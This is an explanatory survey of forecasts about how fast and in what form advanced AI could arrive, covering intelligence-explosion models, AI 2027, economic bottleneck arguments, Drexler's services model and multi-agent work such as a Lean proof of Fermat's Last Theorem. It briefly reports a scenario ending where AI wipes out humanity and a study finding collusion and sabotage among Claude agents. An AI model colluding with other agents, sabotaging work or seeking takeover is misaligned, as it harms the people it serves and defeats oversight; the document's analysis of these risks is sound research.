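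A software explosion could start soonest and happen inside one company, perhaps before many outsiders noticed. It would therefore be the most likely to concentrate power. A full-stack explosion would take longer and require a large industrial base, so more firms and countries would probably take part. One type could also lead to another, since a software explosion might produce AI good enough to design much better chips and run the factories that make them.

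*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how such loops reinforce one another. For example, better software can speed up chip research, and better chips can speed up software research. The model also includes a financial loop, in which AI raises economic output and some of the extra money pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

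This makes the condition easier to meet than in a model of software alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other research lead to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not change this result if automation advances fast enough. Six years is much slower than the most extreme software explosions but still very fast by historical standards.

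### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how automated research might lead to superintelligence. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to help develop the next. China steals one of the company's models but stays a few months behind. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and switches to AI that people can oversee more easily.

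The forecast behind the story estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, using a fixed amount of computing power. It then divides this time by how much AI speeds up the work. A superhuman coder can do the programming work of the best human engineers faster and more cheaply. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any human at AI research, but not necessarily at everything else.

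| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of software progress compared with people alone | Human research needed to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | About 4 years |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | August 2027 | 25 times | About 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | About 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | December 2027 | 2,000 times | |

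For example, research that would take humans four years takes about four months if its speed rises steadily from 5 to 25 times the human pace. The final stretch before ASI, which would take humans 95 years, takes about six weeks because research is by then hundreds of times as fast.

These figures make the assumptions easy to criticise. Nobody has observed software research at 250 times its normal speed, and the estimate of 95 years concerns abilities that no person or machine has ever had. The forecasters gave wide ranges for both figures. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later.

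The group has since found that AI advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure it later raised to about 75%. If the whole timetable stretched in proportion from April 2025, a 65% pace would move the superhuman coder to early 2028 and superintelligence to the spring of 2029. A 75% pace would move them to around November 2027 and November 2028.

This is a fairly good result for such an aggressive forecast, but it provides little evidence about takeoff. The group could grade only predictions about the period before AI automates research. Accurate predictions of benchmark scores or company revenue do not test the scenario's most unusual claim, which is that progress would become hundreds of times as fast after that.

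### The AI Futures Model

The group's later AI Futures Model, published at the end of 2025, calculates progress continuously instead of assigning a speed to each milestone. It starts with the automation of coding and uses METR's time horizons to help estimate when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive.

An automated coder (AC) makes programming labour abundant, but a company still has to choose which experiments to run. Skill at choosing them is called research taste, and a researcher with more of it learns more from the same number of experiments. The time between AC and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) depends mostly on how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes automatic and how quickly it improves afterwards. The gap could be very short if AI already chooses experiments almost as well as the best people, but it could last for years if AI is excellent at programming and poor at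 choosing experiments.

Taste also affects whether progress keeps accelerating after SAR. Suppose the stock of chips is fixed and the company already has all the programming labour it can use, so the number of experiments no longer grows. Research can then speed up only through better taste. Let *m* be the number of times the value of each experiment doubles for each doubling of software efficiency. In this simplified case, progress accelerates only if *m* is greater than 1/*r*.

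If *r* is 1.2, *m* has to be above 0.83 for progress to accelerate. At an *m* of 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would take about 26% longer than the last. In the basic software model, which has no separate limit on experiments, progress would accelerate at the same *r*. Research taste is very hard to measure, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it among the subjects that future models need to cover.

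The gap between a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) depends on how well skill at AI research carries over to other fields, and on how quickly automated researchers can develop the missing skills. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can quickly test changes to its own software, while fields such as biology may require slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research some time before it reached TED-AI.

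The model can produce a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, but its developers no longer consider that typical. In the scenario, AI advances from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. But the forecaster whose median for automated coding was mid-2032 gave only a 30% chance that this step would take less than a year.

By August 2026 the group had also added retraining time to the model, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. Retraining time matters most when the rest of the research process is very fast. A takeoff of a few months was still possible in the revised model, but only if researchers greatly shortened training or found large improvements that needed no retraining. These forecasts came before METR's findings of November 2026.

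## Gradual change limited by bottlenecks and adoption

Most models of automated research don't cover what happens after a company has built far better AI. Many economists and some computer scientists doubt that the rest of the world would then change suddenly. They accept that AI is improving fast and expect it to matter at least as much as electricity did, but think bottlenecks and slow adoption will limit how quickly its effects spread.

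People who expect gradual change disagree about what limits its pace. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to the time that people and organisations need to adopt a technology. The economist Charles Jones points to the tasks that AI can't yet do. Several current and former researchers at Epoch AI expect very fast growth eventually, but think it will come from automating ordinary jobs and building more chips rather than from automating AI research first. The futurist Ramez Naam argues more narrowly that the feedback loop in AI research is too weak to cause runaway progress.

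### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, whose effects will arrive through the same slow process as those of earlier inventions. Normal technologies can still have major effects, and they count electricity and the internet among them. They reject fast takeoff and expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They offer this as the median outcome, without probabilities.

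The process starts with invention, which produces new methods such as large language models. Innovation turns these methods into products. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products, and eventually change how they work to make full use of them. In the programming example from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, the language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and much later everyone might have software tailored to their own needs.

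Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention may shorten the whole process very little. Suppose a new method takes two years to invent, three years to turn into a product and fifteen years to spread through an industry. If AI made invention 50 times as fast, that stage would take about two weeks, but the total would fall only from 20 years to about 18.

A hospital shows why the later stages are slow. Even if an AI lab releases a model that diagnoses patients better than doctors, another company has to connect it to the hospital's records, and regulators may want evidence from trials. The hospital has to retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Much of what the staff know, such as which test results to distrust, is also tacit and may not be in any training data. A more intelligent model would help with some of this work, but it couldn't shorten a two-year trial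 to a week.

This argument doesn't depend on AI progress being disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn that people who came to share their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it.

The argument is much weaker inside an AI company. Its researchers can use a new tool the day they invent it, without having to satisfy a regulator or persuade customers. Narayanan has acknowledged that software engineers and AI researchers were among the first who had to adapt. Hospitals could therefore adopt AI slowly even while a software feedback loop runs very fast in a laboratory.

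*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. Unlike electricity, AI might also do some of the work of adoption itself, by writing the software that connects it to old systems or training the people who will use it.

Narayanan (2026) has since made his position more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it". He argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

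In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a research organisation to study such questions. They listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects that need more evidence. Their view of adoption has changed little since 2025, and they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit society's transformation more than AI's capabilities do. However, they now treat the speed of progress inside laboratories as a more open question.

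### The weak-link argument

Jones's argument would apply even if every firm adopted AI immediately. Most valuable work consists of many interdependent tasks, and total output depends heavily on the slowest essential one, which economists call a weak link. For example, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened its rubber seals, and excellent engines couldn't make up for that.

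Suppose a project takes 100 days. If AI makes 90 days of the work instantaneous and does not speed up the other 10, the project takes 10 days, which is 10 times as fast. Further improvement at the automated tasks makes no difference. If AI makes 99 days of the work instantaneous, the project takes one day, which is 100 times as fast.

The limit on the speedup rises if AI then learns to do the last part too. Cutting the final day to an hour would make the project 2,400 times as fast as it was originally, and doing that day's work instantly would remove the limit. Weak links therefore limit growth most while people still have to do some of the essential work.

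Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend this reasoning to the whole economy. Let *s* be the share of the economy's costs that goes to some set of tasks, and suppose AI can suddenly do unlimited amounts of those tasks. If nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When *σ* is 0.5, the formula gives the same ceilings as the 100-day project.

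| Tasks that AI can do without limit | Output if *σ* is 0.3 | Output if *σ* is 0.5 | Output if *σ* is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work, a third of the economy | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% of the economy | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% of the economy | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

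At Jones and Tonetti's main value of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would make the economy only about a fifth larger. The table also shows that the gain depends heavily on *σ*, especially when AI can do nearly everything. The formula leaves out the gain from people moving to the remaining tasks, which could be substantial.

Economic history gives the argument some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. People who use one are not 100 million times as productive. Average income in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. These inventions may have kept growth from slowing.

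Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks. To estimate how much work machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

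They then simulate the future, including a feedback loop in which automation produces new ideas, which produce more automation. In one version, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than on the existing trend. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones raises the 2040 figure to 13% and concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly!"

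Long-run growth depends almost entirely on whether AI learns to do the last few tasks. If it never learned to do 5% of tasks, unlimited output from the other 95% would make the economy about 3.6 times as large when *σ* is 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the model. If AI learned to do every task, growth would explode. In the version of the model based on private business, these futures look the same for the next 75 years, so ordinary growth over the next few decades would tell us little about which to expect.

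The most direct reply, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts the model but argues that *σ* stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer need human labour. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep some jobs, such as rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class, for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to be more productive than people at any such task that growth requires by about 2030, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Shortages of energy and other physical resources would then limit growth.

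This reply seems right about the mathematics, but its forecast is much less certain because it assumes that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker's abilities within a few years. The post relies partly on the trend in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that physical work will follow a similar path. Jones's slides instead cite self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

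Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links might bring AI's dangers forward even as they delay its benefits. Improving an economy requires strengthening almost all of its links, but someone who used AI to hack the financial system would need to break only one.

### Wide automation before automated research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect much faster growth than Jones does, but also doubt that an intelligence explosion in AI research will cause it. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that research and development (R&D) contributes less to growth than people in the AI industry assume. Output per hour in the United States rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this to R&D, half of it privately funded, and about half of the total to workers having more equipment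 and other capital. The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. A company trying to create the most economic value with AI would therefore use most of it for ordinary work.

They also expect research to be one of the harder jobs to automate fully. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The most important task was handling toxic materials safely. They argue that by the time AI could do the whole job, it could also do most other jobs, and many people would already have lost work to it. They call the resulting takeoff "diffuse and salient", meaning it would happen throughout the economy and everyone would notice.

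The spending figures are good evidence about where AI companies will earn most of their revenue but weaker evidence about the speed of takeoff, because a company can use AI for its own research even if customers pay for something else. Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, most of which happens on computers. Separately, Erdil and Barnett doubt a software explosion because AI research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments.

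Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who share this view, give more specific forecasts in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Both worked at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. They don't find an intelligence explosion plausible, but they expect AGI in 2045 or later and an economy that eventually doubles every year or two. Barnett agrees with Erdil about the mechanism but has a much shorter timeline. According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expects economic transformation in 10 to 15 years and Erdil in 30 to 35 or more.

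### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates how investment in AI and economic growth reinforce each other. It has three connected parts:

1. **AI development.** Spending on chips, factories and research increases effective compute.
2. **Automation.** The computing power used for training determines how many tasks AI can do. The computing power used to run AI determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
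3. **The wider economy.** Digital workers, people and capital together produce output, and part of this output pays for more AI development.

The loop can slow because building chip factories or other capital very quickly costs more, energy limits how much computing is possible, and the supply of land is fixed. Users of the model choose how much computing full automation requires, how easily AI can replace human work, and whether displaced workers all find other jobs or all stop working.

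GATE's main finding is that if more computing power keeps automating more tasks, investment and growth can accelerate together, even before AI can do everything. Some settings produce growth of around 30% a year. This supports the claim that wide automation could be enough for explosive growth, but it doesn't show that wide automation will happen before automated AI research. The model assumes that AI takes over tasks in a fixed order as computing power grows.

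GATE also assumes that investment decisions are made by a single planner who knows what AI will be able to do and wants to maximise people's consumption over time. Real investors know much less. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which GATE's developers expect would usually reduce investment and slow automation. The model leaves out shortages of training data, which would also slow AI, and productivity growth unrelated to AI, which would raise output.

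GATE is least reliable near full automation. Once AI can do every task that people can, the model stops allocating computing power to training, because it doesn't represent abilities beyond human ones. GATE can therefore simulate the economy's path to full automation, but it can't estimate how long AI would then take to become superintelligent.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (September 2026) asks whether even fully autonomous AI research would cause an intelligence explosion. He expects "incredibly rapid" progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself.

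In Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor analogy, that would be a multiplication factor of about 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, an advance worth one month of progress would lead to another worth 0.2 months, then one worth 0.04 months, and so on. The total would be 1.25 months, so AI would speed up its own development only a little.

Naam compares measured progress with the timetable in *AI 2027* and finds no runaway acceleration. He argues that companies need exponentially more resources to keep progress at its present pace, because new ideas are getting harder to find. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to keep progress from slowing. He also cites OpenAI data as evidence that the feedback loop of AI improving AI is weak, and argues that real research is harder than AI benchmarks.

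*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment that supports that last point. Researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished human papers. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the human researchers then graded their work. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the research itself, partly because they ignored feedback and kept going when an approach had clearly failed. Salvaggio argues that recent training methods have produced the largest gains on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, but choosing a promising research question is not one of these tasks.

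The best reply to Naam is in Tadepalli's October 2026 paper, although Tadepalli did not write it as one. His central estimates allow an explosion. The likelier obstacle is the returns to efficiency, for which he gives a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Even at the bottom of that range, the returns would need to be only about 2.2 times as high to allow an explosion, well short of Naam's five to ten times.

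The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models, and Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments. He found that existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, which is enough uncertainty for him and Naam to disagree without either having made an obvious mistake.

Naam's evidence that progress isn't accelerating is somewhat out of date. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help from AI. A doubling is much less than an explosion, but Naam himself warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

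### Predictions about speed and structure

| Position | Speed | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a normal technology | Decades to transform the economy, even if laboratories progress faster | Many firms and institutions adopt AI, and people keep control |
| Weak links | From a slight rise in growth by 2075 to explosive growth before 2060 | Automation spreads across the economy, but the model doesn't include rival AI developers |
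| Wide automation | Years or decades of visible disruption, then output that may double every year or two | AI does work throughout the economy, with no forecast of how many companies own it |
| Naam's critique | Rapid progress without a sudden jump to superintelligence | Self-improvement alone is too weak to carry one project far ahead |

The positions differ more by Christiano's test. In the first, the economy might never double within a single year. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, the economy would probably double over four years before it doubled in one, so the takeoff would be slow in Christiano's sense even though it ends in an explosion. The same is probably true of Erdil and Barnett's wide automation.

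Takeoff could still be fast by Bostrom's measure, which ignores the economy, while Jones's weak links held economic growth to a few per cent a year. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider this unlikely, and Naam argues directly against it, but the weak-link model of the economy doesn't rule it out.

Widespread automation could also leave a few companies in control. If progress depends mainly on spending more on chips, the companies that can afford the most chips have an advantage, and a handful of them could own the AI that does most of the world's work.

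## Has AI developed as services or as general agents?

Most forecasts of how AI will spread through the economy leave open whether it will be specialised or general. A hospital, for example, could use hundreds of specialised programs or many copies of one general agent. Drexler predicted in 2019 that specialised services would do the work and that developers would have no strong practical reason to build general agents. Critics doubted this from the start, and later developments have tested much of it.

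### Early objections

The essayist Gwern Branwen made one important objection in 2016, before Drexler's report came out. He was responding to the idea of keeping AI safe by building only tools, which give people information and leave the decisions to them. Gwern argued that competition would turn tools into agents. A program that trades shares by itself will beat one that recommends trades and waits for somebody to approve each one. Agents should also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem.

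Drexler's model avoids part of this objection because a service can be an agent. A program that trades with a fixed budget and stops at the end of the day would be both. The learning advantages can also stay in the development process, where one AI system chooses the training data for another. But if trading programs earn more with larger budgets and a free choice of markets, competition will lead firms to keep loosening these limits. Drexler partly accepted this in 2023, when he wrote that Darwinian pressures bring out agent-like tendencies over time and that AI can evolve quickly.

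The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler, published his comments on it in 2019. He found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. However, he thought that more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

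On safety, Drexler argued that a system can know a great deal and still have a narrow job, and that its developers can control what information and resources it gets even if nobody understands how it works inside. On competitiveness, he pointed out that human organisations already achieve far more than any individual by coordinating specialists.

Ngo doubted that every job divides so neatly. To write about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and pass the result to another to write up. One integrated system may therefore outperform many separate ones, especially if it learns for itself how to divide up the work.

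Drexler answered that a complex task has the same structure whoever does it. A single opaque system would have to recreate the divisions between subtasks internally, where people couldn't inspect them. This is a good argument for the safety of separate services, but it doesn't show that they would be cheaper or easier to build than one large system. In 2023, Drexler conceded that large language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his claim that general agents would be more complicated than services.

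### Foundation models

Barnett (2023) argues in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that Drexler's report missed the most important change in how companies build AI because it appeared shortly before OpenAI released GPT-2, an early large language model. He reads the report as describing a world in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computation as they can, though he allows that Drexler may not have meant this. That approach made sense in 2018, when training was cheap, but it is extremely wasteful if a model needs 10²⁵ operations of training to perform adequately. Adapting one foundation model to each task costs far less.

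Barnett illustrates the difference with invented prices. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Automating ten tasks costs $10 trillion, and companies will automate the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Very little is automated until somebody pays for the general model, and then automation spreads quickly.

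The critique therefore bears on the speed of takeoff as well as its structure. Barnett guessed that a model able to do almost everything people do would need 100,000 to 10 billion times as much training compute as one barely general enough for a few valuable tasks. He expected a fast takeoff, by Christiano's test, if the lower figure was right. But the lower figure alone doesn't imply a fast takeoff, because a 100,000-fold increase would still take about seven years if effective compute grew fivefold a year. A fast takeoff would also require compute to grow faster, or most of the economic effects to come near the end.

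Barnett still expected some specialisation, because large general models are expensive to run. A company that only needs translations can compress a model until it does little else, while one that wants an AI chief executive would probably pay for as much generality as it could get. Even the specialised models would mostly be built from a few foundation models, so a flaw in one could reappear throughout the economy.

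A commenter on Barnett's post asked who would find all the uses for a foundation model and turn them into products. If the AI did this itself, the result would be close to central planning by an AGI. If the developer did it, it would need an enormous staff or have to hand most of the work to AI. If each business did it separately, some would set their AI up to act autonomously, and so would criminals. The commenter worried most about whether defences against AI-enabled fraud would keep up.

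Foundation models favour concentration among developers, but this doesn't contradict Drexler, who had left open who would own the services. Another commenter remembered him saying that he could easily imagine all the services being housed on one floor of DeepMind's building.

### What Drexler conceded and what he kept

When Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, he wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but that language models had turned out to be one general technology that could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected. A model trained on human writing can imitate many kinds of people, so it could also behave like a dangerous agent, which he called far from reassuring.

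He continued to distinguish what a model can do from the job it is given. Developers can use extra training or instructions to turn a general model into a service with a limited task. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable or safer than a set of services.

This defence is reasonable, but it changes what the model predicts. In 2019, specialisation was largely a claim about how developers would train AI, but by 2023 it was mostly about the roles people would give it. The later claim is easier to satisfy, because people can give almost any general model a limited role.

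Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, predicts that the models themselves will become more specialised too. Large, general models will specialise in interpreting requests, keeping track of context and dividing up the work, while smaller ones supply detailed knowledge. His economic argument is that training computation is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training text, and the best amount of text grows in proportion to size. A model one-tenth as large therefore needs about one-hundredth as much computation to train.

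| Models trained with the same computation | Parameters in each | Parameters in total | Total training text, relative to the single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion | 1 |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion | 100 |

The smaller models could store 10 to 100 times as much knowledge in total and would be much cheaper to run. But under Drexler's assumptions, they would also need 10 to 100 times as much text between them, as the last column of the table shows. If they all read the same text, they would learn much the same things. Each would also need to learn language and basic reasoning before specialising.

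Another reason companies had mostly kept building general models, according to Drexler, was that spending more on one large model was easier than organising hundreds of collaborations with outside experts. The people who know what a model for heart specialists should learn, for example, work in hospitals, not at AI companies. He expected AI assistants to remove this obstacle by helping experts prepare data and train models themselves.

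Drexler's main example of orchestration is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford that uses a language model to direct 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of these contain AI models, but many are ordinary programs, so Biomni is better evidence for specialised tools than for specialised AI. The essay's evidence that the whole industry was reorganising in this way is weaker, because it comes from an AI-written summary that Drexler reproduced without checking. He told readers not to cite its details as facts.

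In a 2026 paper, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues argued that AI "must embrace specialization", according to New Savanna's *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026). They consider AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. They mainly recommend Drexler's direction, and their argument doesn't show that leading developers had taken it.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* (Drexler, 2026) concentrates on what people could do with such systems. In a hypercapable world, AI has greatly expanded people's ability to design, build and deploy complex things. Drexler describes intelligence as a resource that organisations can direct. In his account, several AI systems propose competing plans, others criticise them, and people choose. Specialised systems then carry out limited parts of the chosen plan, while others monitor the results so that people can revise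 it. Large human projects such as spaceflight already work like this, without any one person understanding everything.

Drexler says his essay is not an exercise in prediction, so a rush to build autonomous agents wouldn't refute it. His long-range forecasts have sometimes been far off. According to a comment on *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, he did worst of seven futurists when someone later checked their forecasts from 1995. He had expected uploaded minds and a substantial economy outside the solar system by 2026. The same commenter credits him with predicting in 1986 a global hypertext system. Because his record is mixed, there is reason to judge his claims about AI separately from his other forecasts.

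### The Fermat proof as a test

A good test of Drexler's model is a job that a team of AI agents finished in September 2026, rewriting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995 in a 129-page paper. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

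Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who started a community effort in 2024 to do the same thing, congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026). He noted that the agents had followed an exposition from 1995, while he was formalising a more modern proof.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a researcher directed a team of dozens of agents on a shared platform called Prove2Me. The platform kept a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements from which it would follow. An agent could split a hard statement into parts, and other agents could ask which parts were ready to prove. Each proof went into a separate file so the agents didn't interfere with one another. Earlier attempts without the platform had failed because the agents lost track of the project.

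This closely matches Drexler's description of services. Each agent had a definite task, and Lean could check the result, so nobody had to trust the agent. Checking matters a great deal in long projects. If a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job only 36% of the time. If a checker catches every mistake and the agent can make three independent attempts at each step, the figure rises to more than 99%. Few jobs outside mathematics and programming have such a reliable checker, so success here is weaker evidence that agents could run a company or plan a medical trial.

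Anthropic later repeated the job with 1,000 agents and no Prove2Me. One agent led 999 helpers. They shared a database and code repository but had no internet access. People gave them 60 statements to prove and a one-sentence outline of the proof, but no other guidance on how to prove the theorem or organise themselves beyond the two roles. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. The larger team doesn't account for all of that gain, because the agents also used a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof.

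The second run fits Drexler's model less neatly. The lead and the helpers were all copies of one general model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and differed only in their instructions. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the same generation of models to design electronic devices and solve problems in black hole physics. Drexler's 2019 report led readers not to expect that breadth from a single system.

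The agents also worked for more than a day with great freedom over their methods. They still had a clear finishing point, so they were not AGI agents in Drexler's sense. But the job shows that people can delegate a great deal to AI without specifying the steps, which is much of the attraction for a mathematician.

The way Anthropic releases its models supports Drexler more clearly. The company trains a model, tests it and then offers it in numbered versions. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for general use. Customers' copies don't redesign themselves between versions. However, development and use partly overlap. Anthropic's engineers used the new models for difficult software migrations before releasing them, so a model can do important work for its developer while it is still being tested.

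Many users would like to delegate to AI with fewer limits. In 2023, a commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that people were already trying to make GPT-4 act autonomously. The commenter suggested Drexler might reply that an AI told to make money will probably try the same strategies as a million other AIs and earn an ordinary return. It would do much better only with some private advantage, such as an established business, and then people would probably be overseeing it. This limits what an average user can gain from an open-ended agent, but it doesn't apply to the owner of an AI much better than everyone else's.

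### Whether many copies are one system

Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. One commenter strongly objected that everybody had expected AI to copy itself. The commenter argued that the copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values, so they had little reason to split into factions and it made more sense to count them as one AI.

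Barnett replied that the copies didn't coordinate on any long-term goal. Each one answered a request and stopped, which made GPT-4 a bounded service even though it was very general. He also pointed out that different instructions could give copies different values. He and the commenter disagreed partly about what "unified" means and partly about the future. The commenter expected companies to turn language models into agents whose goals came mostly from training, in which case every copy would have much the same goals.

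Daniel Kokotajlo has made a similar argument about control. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined up to five companies, each with one to three leading AIs running in a million copies, and counted this as "basically 10 minds". On this view, the number of programs running at once is a poor measure of how widely power is spread.

Experiments with groups of agents give some evidence on both sides. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among Claude agents. The agents worked together efficiently when they could treat one another as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result, but did worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy.

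The coordination failures are evidence against treating copies as a single mind. If copies automatically shared one plan, they would not have had so much trouble working as equals. The collusion is a problem for Drexler because his defence against it relies on diversity among systems, which copies of one model mostly lack.

Diversity may also affect how good the work is. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep breakthroughs will come from groups of AI agents that think differently from one another, drawing on research about human groups and complex systems. If they are right, developers have a practical reason to use different models, even if copies are easier to organise. The Fermat project didn't need much diversity, because the agents were formalising a proof that mathematicians already had.

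### General capability from many agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) combine parts of both accounts in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. They call this a patchwork AGI and cite Drexler's services as a precedent. The agents would have complementary skills and tools and pass each task to whichever could do it best.

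Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the request and prompts a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

Tomašev and his colleagues expect costs to encourage this arrangement, because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs. They also point to common standards for how agents communicate, which make it easier to find and combine skills. People might fill the remaining gaps, for example by doing physical work for a network that sets its own goals. The agents could be copies of one base model with different tools and instructions, so the arrangement they describe would require less technical specialisation than Drexler expected in 2019.

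Drexler recommends that people design the system's structure and keep control of the major decisions, whereas a patchwork AGI could emerge without anybody planning it, as companies connect their agents to one another. People might not notice at first, because testing each agent separately would not reveal what the whole network could do. Tomašev and his colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems beyond any member's ability, across many fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

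A patchwork AGI could arrive gradually as agents acquired more skills, or suddenly if somebody introduced a much better way of assigning tasks to them. In the sudden case, the network's abilities would jump even if the underlying models were improving smoothly or not at all, so distributing AI across many agents doesn't guarantee a gradual takeoff.

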